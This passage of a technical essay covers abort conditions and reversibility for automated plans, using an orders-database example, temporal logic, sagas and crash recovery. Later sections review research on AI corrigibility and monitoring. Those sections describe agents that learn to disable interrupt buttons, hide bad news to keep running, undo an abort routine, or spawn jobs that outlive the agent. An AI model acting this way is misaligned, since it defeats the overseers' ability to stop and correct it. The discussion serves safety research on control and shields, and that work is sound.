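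By contrast, the observed part of a run never settles whether GF safe holds. After a year of frozen orders, the agent might still release them and leave everything in order from then on, and after a year of perfect behaviour it might freeze them forever. The same is true of the fourth formula without a deadline, once an order has come and the system has not yet returned. An owner who wants to know during the run whether the plan is still within its guarantee therefore needs a time limit. Recurrence within T adds one to GF safe, so a monitor can report a violation as soon as the system has been outside the safe states for T steps.

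A deadline doesn't help with AG EF safe, because a monitor needs a model of the system's possible moves. If the system stays in p, the record doesn't show whether the move to q exists, since both two-state systems can produce the same record. A single return to safety doesn't show that the property holds either, because some other branch may have no return. With a model, the monitor can at least raise an alarm when the system enters a state from which the model contains no way back to safety.

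### When a possible return implies a deadline

AG EF safe contains no explicit deadline, but it implies one if the system has only n states. If the system can reach the safe set from a given state, the shortest route there never visits the same state twice, because cutting out the loop between the two visits would make it shorter. The route therefore visits at most n states and takes at most n − 1 steps. Hossain and Laroussinie use this fact to translate "until" into formulas without any notion of time, by following only routes that never revisit a state.

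AF safe implies the same limit. If some run spent n moments in a row outside the safe set, it would repeat a state, since at most n − 1 of the n states are unsafe. The system could then go round that loop for ever without reaching a safe state, so AF safe would be false.

This second guarantee does not hold under a fairness assumption. The routine that keeps trying to reconnect needs only two states, "trying" and "connected". If we assume that an attempt eventually succeeds, the routine always reaches "connected", but the number of attempts has no limit.

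Even when the limit of n − 1 applies, it may be too large to be useful. A system described by thirty yes-or-no quantities has about a billion states, so at one minute per step the limit is roughly 2,000 years. Computing the return times backward gives the actual figure, which is usually far smaller.

In a system with infinitely many states, a return to safety may always be possible without there being a single deadline that holds for every state. Suppose an agent starts with one worker program and doubles the number of workers at every step. When its owner calls off the plan, the doubling stops and an abort routine removes the workers, one per step. After k steps there are 2^k workers, so removing them takes 2^k steps. This is always finite, so AG EF "no workers left" is true. But for any deadline of T steps, aborting takes too long once 2^k is greater than T. At one removal per second, aborting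 after 20 steps of doubling takes about twelve days.

AG EF allows the return time to differ from state to state, so it doesn't guarantee one deadline that covers every state. In Lamport's example with two numbers, the return takes longer the further y has drifted from 17. In Yudkowsky's car-painting example, all the machines destroy themselves when the order comes, so the time doesn't grow with their number. If each machine instead had to pass the order on to the copies it had made, one generation per step, the order would need up to 20 steps to reach all of the roughly one million machines after 20 doublings. The number of steps would still grow with each doubling, so no fixed deadline would cover a plan of unlimited length.

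### Deciding the question for infinitely many states

A program cannot examine infinitely many states one by one, so it may be unable to check these conditions. Özkan and Würdemann (2021), in *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems*, distinguish two problems. Both start from a bad condition, such as "an abort order has just come", and a safe condition. The *explicit resilience problem* is to decide, for a given number k, whether the system can reach a safe state within k steps from every bad state it can get into. The *bounded resilience problem* is to decide whether any such k exists.

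No algorithm solves either problem for all systems. If the safe condition can never hold, the system is resilient only if it never reaches a bad state, and no general algorithm can determine whether it does.

Özkan and Würdemann find algorithms for a more restricted class. Their systems are *graph transformation systems*, in which a state is a network of labelled points and lines, and each move replaces one piece of the network with another. In one example, a factory supplies a warehouse, which supplies two shops. Customers buy products, and accidents in the warehouse destroy them. A state is safe when the warehouse and both shops each have at least one product. Özkan and Würdemann note that 17 steps are always enough to return to a safe state after a purchase or an accident, and their algorithm computes the smallest number of steps that is always enough.

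The algorithm works backwards from the safe states, like the computation of the backward reachable set. Each round produces an infinite set, but a finite list of its smallest members describes it completely. This works under several conditions:

- A larger network can do whatever a smaller one inside it can do, in the same number of steps.
- Paths in the networks have a limited length, although the number of separate pieces may grow without limit.
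- Adding things to a safe state never makes it unsafe, and removing things from a bad state never stops it from being bad.
- Someone supplies the smallest networks among those the system can reach.

Under the first three conditions, the rounds stop adding states after a finite number of steps. So if a return is always possible in these systems, one deadline works for every state, as in finite systems. Without the fourth condition, Özkan and Würdemann can still compute upper and lower bounds on the answer. They suspect that both problems become unsolvable if a larger network may need more steps than a smaller one, but they leave this open.

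The worker example falls outside these results because its safe condition, "no workers are left", becomes false as soon as one worker appears, whereas "every shop has a product" remains true when more products arrive. Many aborts have goals like "no workers are left", since they are meant to leave nothing running.

Some results cover such goals when there is no deadline. A set of states is a *home space* if the system can reach it from every state that it can get into, which is the AG EF property. *Invariants and Home Spaces in Transition Systems and Petri Nets* (2023) traces the term to work from 1983 and recommends home spaces for analysing resilience. Jančar and Leroux (2022), in *On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and its Ackermannian Complexity*, prove that an algorithm can decide whether a set is a home space when the system is a *Petri net*. Its state is a list of counts, and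 each move subtracts fixed amounts from some counts and adds fixed amounts to others. The target may be a set such as "exactly zero workers".

Their method checks whether the system can reach a hopeless state, meaning one from which it can no longer reach the home space. Every state that follows a hopeless state is also hopeless. It is therefore enough to find a smaller set of hopeless states that the system can reach from every other hopeless state, and then check whether the system can get into that set. For "back in state A", the database's smaller set consists of state E and the corrupt state. The late minutes of C are hopeless too, but they all lead to corruption, so they don't need a separate check.

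Suppose each worker can either start one more worker or stop. This is a Petri net, and "no workers" is a home space because every worker can stop. The algorithm could establish this, but it wouldn't show that no fixed deadline is possible. Jančar and Leroux show that the general procedure's worst-case running time grows like the Ackermann function, which outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, no such algorithm exists. A firm can avoid the problem by limiting what the agent may start. If there are at most 100 workers and no new ones start after the order, stopping them one at a time takes at most 100 steps.

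## Whose actions the return depends on

A Petri net passes the home-space test if some sequence of moves leads back to the target, whoever makes those moves. An owner who wants to call off a plan also needs to know who has to act. "The system can return to the safe set" can mean three different things:

- The return is *possible* if some sequence of events leads to the safe set. The sequence may include favours from other people and lucky accidents.
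- The return is *enforceable* if the agent has a strategy, meaning a rule for choosing its actions, that leads to the safe set whatever the environment does.
- The return is *built in* if the abort routine that somebody has actually installed leads to the safe set whatever the environment does.

The CTL operator EF expresses only that a return is possible. Suppose that in the model of the orders database, someone may find a forgotten copy of the old database after the agent has deleted the original. Then EF "back in state A" is true even in state E, although nobody can make this discovery happen.

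### An undo that needs someone's consent

Suppose the provider that hosts the old database has to consent before anyone can undo the split in C. The agent can ask each minute. If the provider consents, the twelve-minute undo starts at once, and the provider cannot stop it. If the provider doesn't consent, the minute passes and nothing changes. Neither finishing the move nor undoing it from D needs consent. The firm will accept only the old database, state A.

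The provider's decision is a disturbance. To find the states with an enforceable return, a program works backwards from the target as before, but uses a stricter *predecessor operator*:

Pre(S) = all allowed states x for which some action u puts f(x, u, d) in S for every disturbance d

R(i+1) = R(i) together with Pre(R(i))

The agent has to choose the action u before it knows the disturbance d. Replacing "every disturbance" with "some disturbance" gives the states from which a return is possible. Replacing "some action u" with the routine's own action in state x gives the states from which the return is built into the routine.

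If the order to abort comes at minute 0 of C, the results are as follows:

| Kind of return | Course of events | Time to reach A |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | The provider consents at the first request | 12 minutes |
| Enforceable | The agent finishes the move and undoes it from D | 35 minutes |
| Built in, if the routine asks up to minute 3, then finishes and undoes from D | The provider never consents | 39 minutes at worst |
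| Not built in, if the routine only ever tries to undo | The provider never consents | Never; the records become corrupt |

With a deadline of 12 minutes, a return to A is possible from any point up to minute 3 of C, provided the agent has not begun to finish. But it is enforceable only from A, B, and those states of C in which an undo is already on schedule.

The firm can recover those states by having the agent obtain binding consent while the system is still in A, which makes an undo enforceable up to minute 3 again. A promise from the provider to consent within two minutes helps less, because the order then has to come by minute 1 and the return may take 14 minutes.

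If the routine has access to the full state, engineers can always turn an enforceable return into a built-in one. They program the routine to take, in each state, the action that justified including that state in the region, as with Lamport's rule of always shortening the route. Someone still has to install that routine, and the firm may instead have installed the one that only tries to undo.

### A logic that names the players

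*Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997, can express that a return is enforceable. It replaces the A and E of CTL with a list of players in double brackets:

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F back

This formula is true if the agent has a strategy that leads to state A, whatever the other players do. The formula ⟨⟨agent, provider⟩⟩F back is true if the agent and provider can reach A by working together. If F is limited to 12 minutes, only the second formula is true at minute 0 of C, unless the provider has already consented.

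If the brackets list every player, the formula means the same as EF back, because all the players together can choose any run. If they list nobody, it means AF back, because every run has to lead to A. ATL can therefore express both CTL operators, as well as the cases where the brackets list only some of the players. An owner can check AG⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F back to find out whether the agent can return from every point of the plan.

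### Keeping completion possible

Control engineers have used a related condition since the 1980s. In Ramadge and Wonham's theory of *supervisory control*, a machine moves from state to state through events. A supervisor watches these events and can forbid some, such as starting a motor, but not others, such as a customer pressing a button. The designers mark the states in which a task is complete. The supervisor is *nonblocking* if every state the supervised machine can reach has a path to a marked state, which is the AG EF condition with "complete" in place of "safe".

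*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2017) illustrates supervisory control theory with a coffee machine. Once a customer has pressed the button, the unsupervised machine can grind and brew any number of times before it pours the coffee and returns to its starting state. Nothing blocks the machine, because it can always pour, but it might also grind and brew forever. Ehlers and colleagues compare a supervisor to a parent, who can forbid things but cannot make them happen.

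The path to completion may also depend on events outside the supervisor's control. Suppose that split orders did no damage and an undo were the only way out of C. If the provider might stay silent forever but never refuses for good, the plan meets the nonblocking condition, because consent remains possible. If the provider can refuse for good, the plan fails the condition, because no path leads back after the refusal. The condition therefore rules out plans in which the environment can permanently block every way back, but it allows plans in which the way back depends on the environment acting.

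*Reactive synthesis*, in which a program constructs a controller from a logical specification, can require that the system eventually reaches the goal, but this makes it harder to leave the system as much freedom as possible. Ehlers and colleagues show that if any nonblocking supervisor exists, there is a single most permissive one, which forbids an event only when it must. There is generally no such controller when the system must eventually reach the goal. In their example, a system can go back and forth between two states and can move from either to the goal. A controller that forces the move to the goal after a fixed number of trips guarantees arrival, but another controller could always allow one more trip. A controller that sets no limit doesn't guarantee arrival, because the system could go back and forth forever.

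A deadline solves this problem for an abort, because missing it can count as a failure. The filter based on the viability kernel is then the most permissive controller.

Most synthesis programs accept only LTL, which cannot express AG EF. Khalimov works around this limit by giving the controller extra outputs that must show the required paths exist. For an abortable plan, the controller would have to keep outputting a way back as it runs.

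### States that the routine cannot tell apart

An abort routine may not have access to the full state. Suppose it takes over at minute 11 of C after the agent has crashed, with no record of which operation was under way. The firm now accepts either A or D.

| What was under way | If the routine undoes | If the routine finishes |
|---|---|---|
| An undo begun at minute 3, with 4 minutes left | Reaches A at minute 15 | Needs 5 minutes, so the records become corrupt |
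| A finish begun at minute 9, with 3 minutes left | Needs 12 minutes, so the records become corrupt | Reaches D at minute 14 |

Each state has a way back, but neither finishing nor undoing works in both. The routine can't stop to check which state it is in, because undoing would take all 4 remaining minutes. A minute earlier, finishing would still have worked in both states.

Standard ATL assumes that every player sees the full state, so ⟨⟨routine⟩⟩F safe is true in both rows of the table. To account for missing information, a program has to run the backward computation on sets of states that the routine cannot tell apart, and find one action that works for every state in the set. This takes much more computation, since 30 states form about a billion sets. It is usually easier to have the agent record each operation where the routine can read it.

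### Whether the agent will cooperate

In state B, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F safe is true, yet the agent can keep the orders frozen forever. An enforceable return means that the agent is able to reach a safe state, but it may ignore the command to abort or prevent it from arriving. Three results from AI alignment address this problem.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) point out in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that an agent that learns from rewards may learn to disable its interrupt button, because interruptions reduce its rewards. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats preventing this as one part of *corrigibility*, the broader aim of building agents that let their makers correct them.

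Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption as part of the agent rather than its surroundings. When someone presses the button, a separate *interruption policy* takes over the agent's actions, while the agent keeps learning as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The agent is *safely interruptible* if its own choices still approach those that would be best without interruptions. Q-learning, a common learning method, already has this property because it values each situation by the best action available there. Sarsa, a related method, needs a small change because it uses the action the agent actually takes next, which the interruption may have imposed.

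This removes one reason for the agent to tamper with the button, but the guarantee concerns the long run. An agent that people always stop in the same place cannot learn what lies beyond it, so Orseau and Armstrong let the agent's own policy override the interruption at random, less and less often. On the schedule for their most general agent, the policy would still override the interruption at about 7% of steps after a million steps. A twelve-step undo would then finish without being overridden only about 41% of the time. Once the agent has finished learning, its designers can make every interruption binding.

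The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. The orders database violates this assumption, since nothing leads out of E or the corrupt state. Where the assumption holds, the agent can always get back to safety, so the proofs already assume much of what an abort condition requires.

An agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to prepare for an abort. It would not ask for the provider's consent in advance, because that consent is useful only if someone calls off the move. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case where people interrupt an agent at 2 a.m. every night and it should put its tasks in order first. They think this may need a completely different solution.

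Carey and Everitt consider the agent and the person overseeing it together. Their condition, *shutdown instructability*, requires obedience, caution and *vigilance*. A vigilant person requests shutdown whenever the available information implies that shutting down would be better than continuing. The agent has to ensure this vigilance, so it cannot keep itself running by hiding bad news. Obedience must hold even for requests that would never normally arise. If all three requirements are met, the expected outcome for the person is at least neutral.

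Vigilance matters because an abort routine does nothing until someone gives the order. But how much vigilance helps depends on what shutdown would do. If the agent can only halt, a vigilant person who finds a minor fault in the new database at minute 5 of C may reasonably let the move continue, because stopping would corrupt the records.

Carey and Everitt represent the world after shutdown with a single number, the expected outcome. Their model does not describe how the agent shuts down, how long this takes or what it leaves behind. They acknowledge that shutdown needs a better definition, because switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and switching off one that has handed its work to other agents may achieve nothing. Requiring a return to a safe set within a fixed time would supply part of that definition.

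Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes the off switch part of the agent's objective. The agent has five aims, weighted so that safety prevails over the task: deferring to people, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, keeping its impact low and doing its task. The switch-access term is

U₂ = −|p_before − p_after|

where p is the agent's estimate, before and after its action, of the probability that the switch works. The term is meant to give the agent a reason to leave the switch alone even when nobody is about to use it.

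The formula penalises any change, so an agent that repairs a switch, raising p from 0.6 to 1, loses as much as one that damages it by the same amount. The definition of a working switch in the July 2025 version is also circular. A switch works if an order to stop leads to a shutdown state, but the shutdown states are defined to include every state that such an order leads to, so even a disconnected switch counts as working. Fixing the definition requires specifying the shutdown states independently of the switch, as the firm does when it writes down a safe set. Nayebi's proof for a single decision still holds, because the agent's deference already makes it wait for approval, and waiting leaves the switch untouched.

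In the version for many decisions, shutdown puts the whole modelled world into a state that never changes again, so the model leaves out delayed harm, such as the corruption that follows a halt in C. Nayebi assumes that shutdown is harmless on average, but only for a shutdown before the agent has done anything.

### Giving the abort to a separate routine

The firm could try to avoid depending on the agent's cooperation by having a separate routine carry out the abort. In ATL, the condition becomes ⟨⟨routine⟩⟩F safe, which treats the agent as part of the environment. If the agent can still act, it may ruin the abort, for instance by switching from undoing to finishing and so reversing the routine's progress. The routine therefore has to start by cutting off access to both databases for the agent and everything it has started.

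After that, the agent's obedience no longer matters. This is a considerable gain because engineers can check a short, fixed routine far more easily than a capable agent. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate his conditions. This result matters especially for agents that an attacker may have altered.

But the agent still determines where the routine has to begin, and it could delete the old database before any order comes. If only A is acceptable, the firm has to check AG⟨⟨routine⟩⟩F back in a model that includes everything the agent could do, not just what it plans to do. The database passes this check only if a filter on the agent's actions, often called a shield, blocks the deletion. The shield could also stop the agent from splitting the orders until the provider's consent is on file.

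The routine and the person who gives the order also need reliable information. If the agent's log is the only record of which operation is under way, a false entry does as much harm as a missing one. A person who hears about the new database only from the agent may not learn of a fault in time. The firm can depend less on the agent by having the databases record each operation themselves and by testing the new database directly.

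## What a test on the current state misses

Even a well-informed routine that always returns the orders database to A can leave damage behind. Invariance, timed return and the temporal formulas all test whether the current state belongs to some set of states, or can still reach it. These tests can use only what the model records in each state, and their results depend on which states someone put in the set.

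### A message that no undo can recall

Suppose the agent emails the firm's customers when the system reaches D, telling them to use a new order page. An hour later the firm calls off the move, and after another 30 minutes the old database is back in sole use. The system is in A, so it passes every test described so far. But the customers still have the email, and some of them will go to a page that no longer takes orders.

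A state, as defined earlier, has to record only what affects the system's later moves. The two databases work the same way whether or not the email was sent, so a correct model may omit the email. Such a model is enough to predict what the system will do, but not to judge what harm the plan has done.

A *history variable*, a part of the state that records whether something has happened, fixes this. Here a yes-or-no flag is enough. It splits A into two states, "A, not emailed" and "A, emailed", and the firm has to decide whether the safe set includes the second. If it doesn't, nobody can abort the plan from D onward, because no action resets the flag. The firm can avoid this by sending the email only after its final confirmation.

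A counter can record harm that builds up, as when an agent repeatedly freezes orders for ten minutes and then releases them for one. If the state includes the day's total frozen minutes, and a total above 30 counts as a failure, a filter based on the viability kernel blocks the fourth freeze before it begins.

Each flag doubles the number of states, so twenty flags multiply it by about a million. Someone also has to foresee which events will matter. A flag for the email doesn't record that a supplier read the new database in the meantime and ordered materials based on it.

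### Compensating for what cannot be undone

The firm might accept "A, emailed" if the customers also receive a correction. Database researchers call such a step a *compensating* action. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, apply the idea to long transactions, units of work that tie up a database and keep shorter ones waiting. They split a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, a *saga*, and let other users' transactions run between them. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions amend the part that has already run.

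The compensating actions usually run in reverse order, as in a recent adaptation for AI agents that Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe in *POLAR*. As a saga, the move might look like this:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Copy the data to the new database | Delete the copy |
| Split the orders | Bring the old database up to date and end the split |
| Switch to the new database | Switch back to split orders |
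| Email the customers | Email a correction |
| Delete the old database | None |

Reverse order protects the data, because deleting the copy first would lose every order that only the new database holds. But in reverse order the routine also sends the correction first, half an hour before the old order page works again. Whoever writes the saga has to notice this and move the correction to the end.

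In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) define compensation as producing a consistent state, which may differ from the state that would exist if the original transaction had never run. When a customer returns goods, for instance, the shop gives a refund or store credit, but the sale may already have triggered an order to a supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. Whether the shop reverses those effects too is a matter of policy, and the compensating action does only what its author specified. The paper excludes actions that nothing can compensate for, such as dispensing cash or firing a missile.

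The traditional alternative is to abort every transaction that has read the cancelled one's data, then every transaction that has read theirs, and so on. In the database example, that could mean cancelling every order customers have placed since the split.

In the formal model, compensation is an additional action that sets a second flag, "corrected", and the firm adds the state "A, emailed and corrected" to the safe set. A program can then compute the condition as before, but only because the firm has decided that a corrected email does no lasting harm.

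### Jobs that outlive the agent

Suppose the agent starts a job on the firm's server to copy the data in B. The copying takes seven minutes, and then the job itself splits the orders, which begins C. At minute 3 of B the firm calls off the move, and by minute 5 the abort routine has released the orders and the system is back in A. But the job is still running, so at minute 7 it splits the orders, and fifteen minutes later the records are corrupt.

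"A with the job running" is therefore not a safe state, although someone who checks only the databases can't distinguish it from A. Adding a register of running processes to the state fixes this, provided A counts as safe only when the register is empty. If each of *k* jobs may or may not be running, the register has 2^k possible values, and more if the jobs' progress matters. If jobs can start further jobs without limit, the model has infinitely many states.

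*Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) adds such a register to belief–desire–intention agents, which are programs that store beliefs about the world, adopt goals and pursue them with plans from a library. A programmer can give each plan an *abort method*, code that cleans up when the agent abandons the plan. Before starting a piece of work, the agent records it as active, along with the tasks it belongs to, and it deletes the record when the work ends. To abort a plan, the agent first aborts all the plan's active subtasks, then waits until none is active before running the plan's own abort method. If it dropped the plan at once, it would skip the subtasks' clean-up.

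In their example, an agent helps an employee, Alice, submit a paper to a conference. It has obtained a paper number from the company's registry and is waiting for her manager's permission to publish while it tracks her progress with the writing. Alice then decides not to attend. The agent stops waiting, tells the manager that Alice no longer needs permission, and only then cancels the paper number. If one of two parallel subtasks fails and the whole task fails with it, the agent aborts the other subtask in the same way.

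This order affects the deadline. If the subtasks can clean up side by side, the time needed to abort a task *v* is

T(v) = c(v) + the largest T(w) among its active subtasks w

where c(v) is the time that the task's own abort method takes. With tasks nested three deep and four minutes of clean-up at each level, an abort takes twelve minutes. If the subtasks have to clean up one after another, their times add up instead.

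Abort methods run only for work still under way. If the manager has already given permission when Alice changes her mind, that subtask is finished, so its abort method doesn't run. The example's other abort method cancels only the paper number, so nobody tells the manager. A saga would handle this case because it compensates for finished steps. An abort routine therefore needs a list of what has finished as well as a register of what is running.

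### When the abort itself stops halfway

Thangarajah and colleagues assume that abort methods always finish, never fail and are never themselves aborted. They assume this to prevent an endless chain of clean-ups, and they admit that it isn't realistic. If an abort method fails, the agent stops running it. Korth and colleagues also require a compensating transaction to complete once it has begun.

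In C, a short interruption can ruin the abort. Suppose the routine starts its twelve-minute undo at minute 3 and would finish at minute 15, just in time. At minute 9 the computer running it crashes and restarts a minute later. Even if the routine has saved its progress, it has six minutes of work left and finishes at minute 16, after the records have become corrupt. Only finishing the move, which takes five minutes, can still save them, and a routine that can only undo can't do that.

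File systems have this problem whenever a computer loses power. Moving a file between folders takes two steps, removing its name from one folder and adding it to the other. After a crash between the steps, the file may appear in both folders or in neither. Disks also reorder writes to save time, so a later change may survive a crash when an earlier one doesn't. *Certifying a Crash-safe File System* (Chen, 2016) reports that the developers of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, took six years to discover that two of its optimisations could together expose deleted data after a crash.

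Chen built a file system called FSCQ, with a machine-checked proof that it recovers correctly from any sequence of crashes. For this proof he and his colleagues developed *Crash Hoare logic*. Ordinary Hoare logic describes a program C by a precondition P and a postcondition Q: if P is true before C runs, Q is true afterwards. Crash Hoare logic adds a crash condition R, which covers every state in which C might stop partway:

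{P} C {Q} {R}

If two programs run one after the other, the crash condition of the pair is "R₁ or R₂", because the crash may happen during either. The recovery procedure has to work from every state that this condition covers. To make recovery repeatable, Chen also proves that

the crash condition of recovery implies the precondition of recovery

so wherever recovery stops, it can begin again.

FSCQ achieves this with a log. Before an operation changes any of the main data, it writes all its intended changes in the log and marks the entry as complete. After a crash, the recovery procedure applies the complete entries and ignores the incomplete ones. It can safely repeat this because writing the same value in the same place twice has the same result as writing it once. An abort routine also needs steps that are safe to repeat. For example, it can repeat "set the stock to 140", but repeating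 "add 20 to the stock" makes the figure wrong.

The same condition fits the model of states and transitions if a crash counts as a disturbance that may happen during the abort. The routine then needs a region of states where every step it takes, completed or interrupted, leads to a state in the same region. This property, forward invariance under the routine, guarantees only that the routine can always try again, so an abort also needs a proof that the routine reaches the safe set once the crashes stop.

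Chen's guarantee describes the state after recovery has finished, and it puts no limit on how many times recovery may crash first. An abort with a deadline does need a limit. If there can be at most *m* interruptions, and each costs at most *q* minutes of downtime and lost work, the undo has to start no later than

minute 3 − m·q of C

A two-minute interruption moves the latest time the undo can start from minute 3 to minute 1. If two such interruptions are possible, even an undo that starts at minute 0 may finish too late.

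FSCQ's recovery may also end in either of two states. If the log entry was incomplete, the old state remains, and if it was complete, recovery finishes the operation. File system users want this behavior, but an owner who has called off a plan may accept only the old state. That owner can no longer abort safely once the entry is marked as complete.

### Safe sets that are too large or too small

Adding states to the safe set can never make a plan less abortable, because every route into the smaller set also leads into the larger one. If every allowed state counts as safe, every plan that avoids failure is abortable with a deadline of zero. If the firm wrongly includes just B, an abort may end there with orders still frozen.

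The opposite extreme is to accept only the exact state in which the plan began. Researchers in AI planning study a similar requirement as *action reversibility*, the question of whether an agent can undo an action's effects. Med, Chrpa and colleagues (2024), in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, extended it to actions with several possible outcomes. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, add costs to their two definitions:

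- An action is *weakly* reversible within a budget *k* if, after each of its possible outcomes, some course of events costing at most *k* leads back to the state before the action.
- It is *strongly* reversible within *k* if the agent has a strategy that always leads back to that state and never costs more than *k*.

They illustrate this with a shopping agent. Returning a shipped item costs 10, and every other action costs 1. When the agent tries to add an item to the cart, either the item is added or it is unavailable. The agent can restore the previous state with one action in either case, by removing the item or searching again, so adding is strongly reversible within a cost of 1.

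Placing the order is much harder to reverse exactly. The agent can cancel an order that hasn't shipped and return one that has, but neither action puts the item back in the cart. The agent has to search for it and add it again, which brings the total cost to at least 3 or 12. Adding the item may fail any number of times, so the cost has no upper limit, even assuming that repeated attempts eventually succeed.

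But someone who cancels a purchase doesn't need a full cart. If the safe set contains every state with nothing on order, an abort costs 1 before shipping and 10 after it. A modeller who required exact restoration would find that no finite budget is enough, even though reaching the safe set never costs more than 10.

A fixed abort routine also cannot always restore the exact starting state. If an agent overwrites a customer's address, the resulting state is the same whatever the old address was, so no routine can restore the old address unless the agent saved it first. Canonaco and colleagues call reversal *uniform* when one strategy works from every starting state under consideration. Uniformity is hard to define for general action templates, such as "move any order to any database". Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) found that some questions about the reversibility of such templates are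 undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case.

When every action has a single outcome and there are no disturbances, an agent can return exactly to the start from every point in a plan if and only if each action is reversible where the plan uses it. If each action is reversible, the agent can undo them one by one, beginning with the last. Conversely, if the agent can get back to the start after some action, it can then repeat the plan's earlier actions to restore the state before that one. Requiring exact restoration conflicts with the repair for history, because once a permanent flag records the email, no plan that sends one can be fully reversed. If the state includes a clock, no plan can be fully reversed.

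A useful safe set lies between these extremes, and someone has to specify which differences from the starting state are acceptable. For the database, leftover temporary files may not matter, but every order that customers placed during the move has to survive. The right set can also depend on why the firm called off the move, so the firm may need a separate set and a separate backward computation for each reason. The abort command then has to include the reason. Without it, the routine can safely aim only for states that belong to all the sets, and there may be none within reach.

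### Why total impact needs a baseline

The firm can use flags, a register, a repeatable abort routine and a carefully chosen safe set to show that every abort ends acceptably. Yudkowsky also asks that the partly executed plan and the abort together have little impact, whenever the order to abort comes. Impact is a difference, so measuring it requires a baseline to compare the outcome with.

Korth and colleagues give an example that shows why the comparison matters. A flight has 100 seats, of which 95 are reserved, and the airline has rejected 10 booking requests. One customer reserves the last five seats. Another asks for three, and the airline rejects the request because the flight is full. The first customer then cancels.

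| | Seats reserved | Requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first booking | 95 | 10 |
| After the booking and its cancellation | 95 | 11 |
| If the first booking had never happened | 98 | 10 |

Only a counter has changed since the starting state, but three people have lost seats they would otherwise have had. All three rows obey the rule against overbooking, so a safe set based on that rule contains them all.

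A more precise safe set wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the second customer had asked for six seats instead of three. The airline would have rejected the request even without the first booking, and the final figures would again be 95 and 11. In this case, the booking and its cancellation would have changed nothing. Since the same final state can occur with or without a real loss, no set of final states can separate the two cases.

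Yudkowsky's demand therefore involves two runs. Let x(t) be the state after *t* steps of the plan and a complete abort, and let y(t) be the state at the same moment in a *baseline* run, in which the agent never started the plan. The condition is

for every t: the distance between x(t) and y(t) is at most ε

where someone has to choose both the measure of distance and the tolerance ε.

Korth and colleagues make the same comparison with zero tolerance. They call an execution *sound* if it ends in a state that the other transactions could have produced without the cancelled one. The airline example isn't sound, though they consider its outcome acceptable. They prove that compensation is sound if its operations *commute* with those of the other transactions, meaning that their order makes no difference. If only 80 seats were reserved at first, the number would go from 80 to 85, then to 88, and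 back to 83 after the cancellation. Without the first booking, it would go from 80 to 83. Near the capacity limit, the operations don't commute, because the second request succeeds only if it comes after the cancellation. They also define weaker forms of soundness, which only require the two final states to be related in some chosen way. One form, for example, requires any consistency rule that would have held without the transaction to hold after the compensation too.

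A modeller can include the baseline in the state by running two copies of the model under the same disturbances, one with the plan and one without. A pair of states counts as safe if the two are close enough, and the methods for invariance and timed return then apply to pairs. A model with *n* states becomes one with up to n² pairs. Predicting what other people would have done without the plan is harder. A log of the flight's bookings contains the rejected request, but only the airline's booking rule shows that the request would otherwise have succeeded. This is why Korth and colleagues model transactions as programs that can respond to different circumstances, rather than as fixed records of what they did. The firm has no such program for the customers who read its email.

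Simpler baselines give the wrong answer. If the firm compares the outcome with the state when the plan began, an abort that deletes all the orders placed since then scores better than one that keeps them. If it instead compares the outcome with what would happen if the agent halted when ordered to abort, the baseline at minute 5 of C leads to corrupt records. Saving the records then counts as a large impact, and letting them become corrupt counts as none.

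## Abort conditions for AI agents that use software tools

The orders database has few states and fixed durations, but an agent built on a language model works in surroundings that nobody has described so completely. It acts through *tool calls*, requests to run a program that reads a file, changes a booking or sends an email. It chooses each call based on its *transcript*, the full record of instructions, calls and replies so far, and its developers may replace the underlying model within months. In 2025 and 2026 several research groups nevertheless applied reachability and temporal logic to such agents. Their systems differ greatly in what happens when the agent stops.

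### Turning a transcript into a state

A transcript can grow without limit, so a program can't work backwards through all possible transcripts. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) use *predicate abstraction*, which replaces the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts, or *predicates*, such as "the agent may write files" or "an irreversible call has gone through". With *k* predicates there are at most 2^k states. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which hands control to a person and ends the episode. A shield lists the actions permitted in each state, always including HALT.

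Baheri and Wei make four assumptions about this model:

- The current predicates and the chosen action settle the probabilities of the next state, and the rest of the transcript adds nothing.
- Unsafe states are permanent, or *absorbing*.
- From every state that is not unsafe, HALT leads with certainty to a safe end state.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model makes it.

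They then compute the risk backwards:

V₀(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a of E[Vₖ₋₁(next state), given s and a]

Unsafe states keep the value 1 and the safe end state keeps the value 0, so Vₖ(s) is the probability of harm within *k* calls under the worst agent that the shield permits. In the earlier computation of an enforceable return, the agent tried to reach safety and the environment opposed it. Here the agent is the opponent and the environment moves at random, so the bound also covers an agent that an attacker has taken over or a model that nobody has built yet.

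The probabilities are unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of earlier episodes. For each state-action pair, they fix in advance how many observations to use, then assume the worst probabilities compatible with those observations. If a pair has too few observations, they assume the worst of its possible results, which an engineer must have listed. They can then state with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, that no admitted agent causes harm with more than a given probability within T calls.

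In a check on a small grid with known true probabilities, the shield's certified risk was 7.2%, and the exact worst case was 0.9%.

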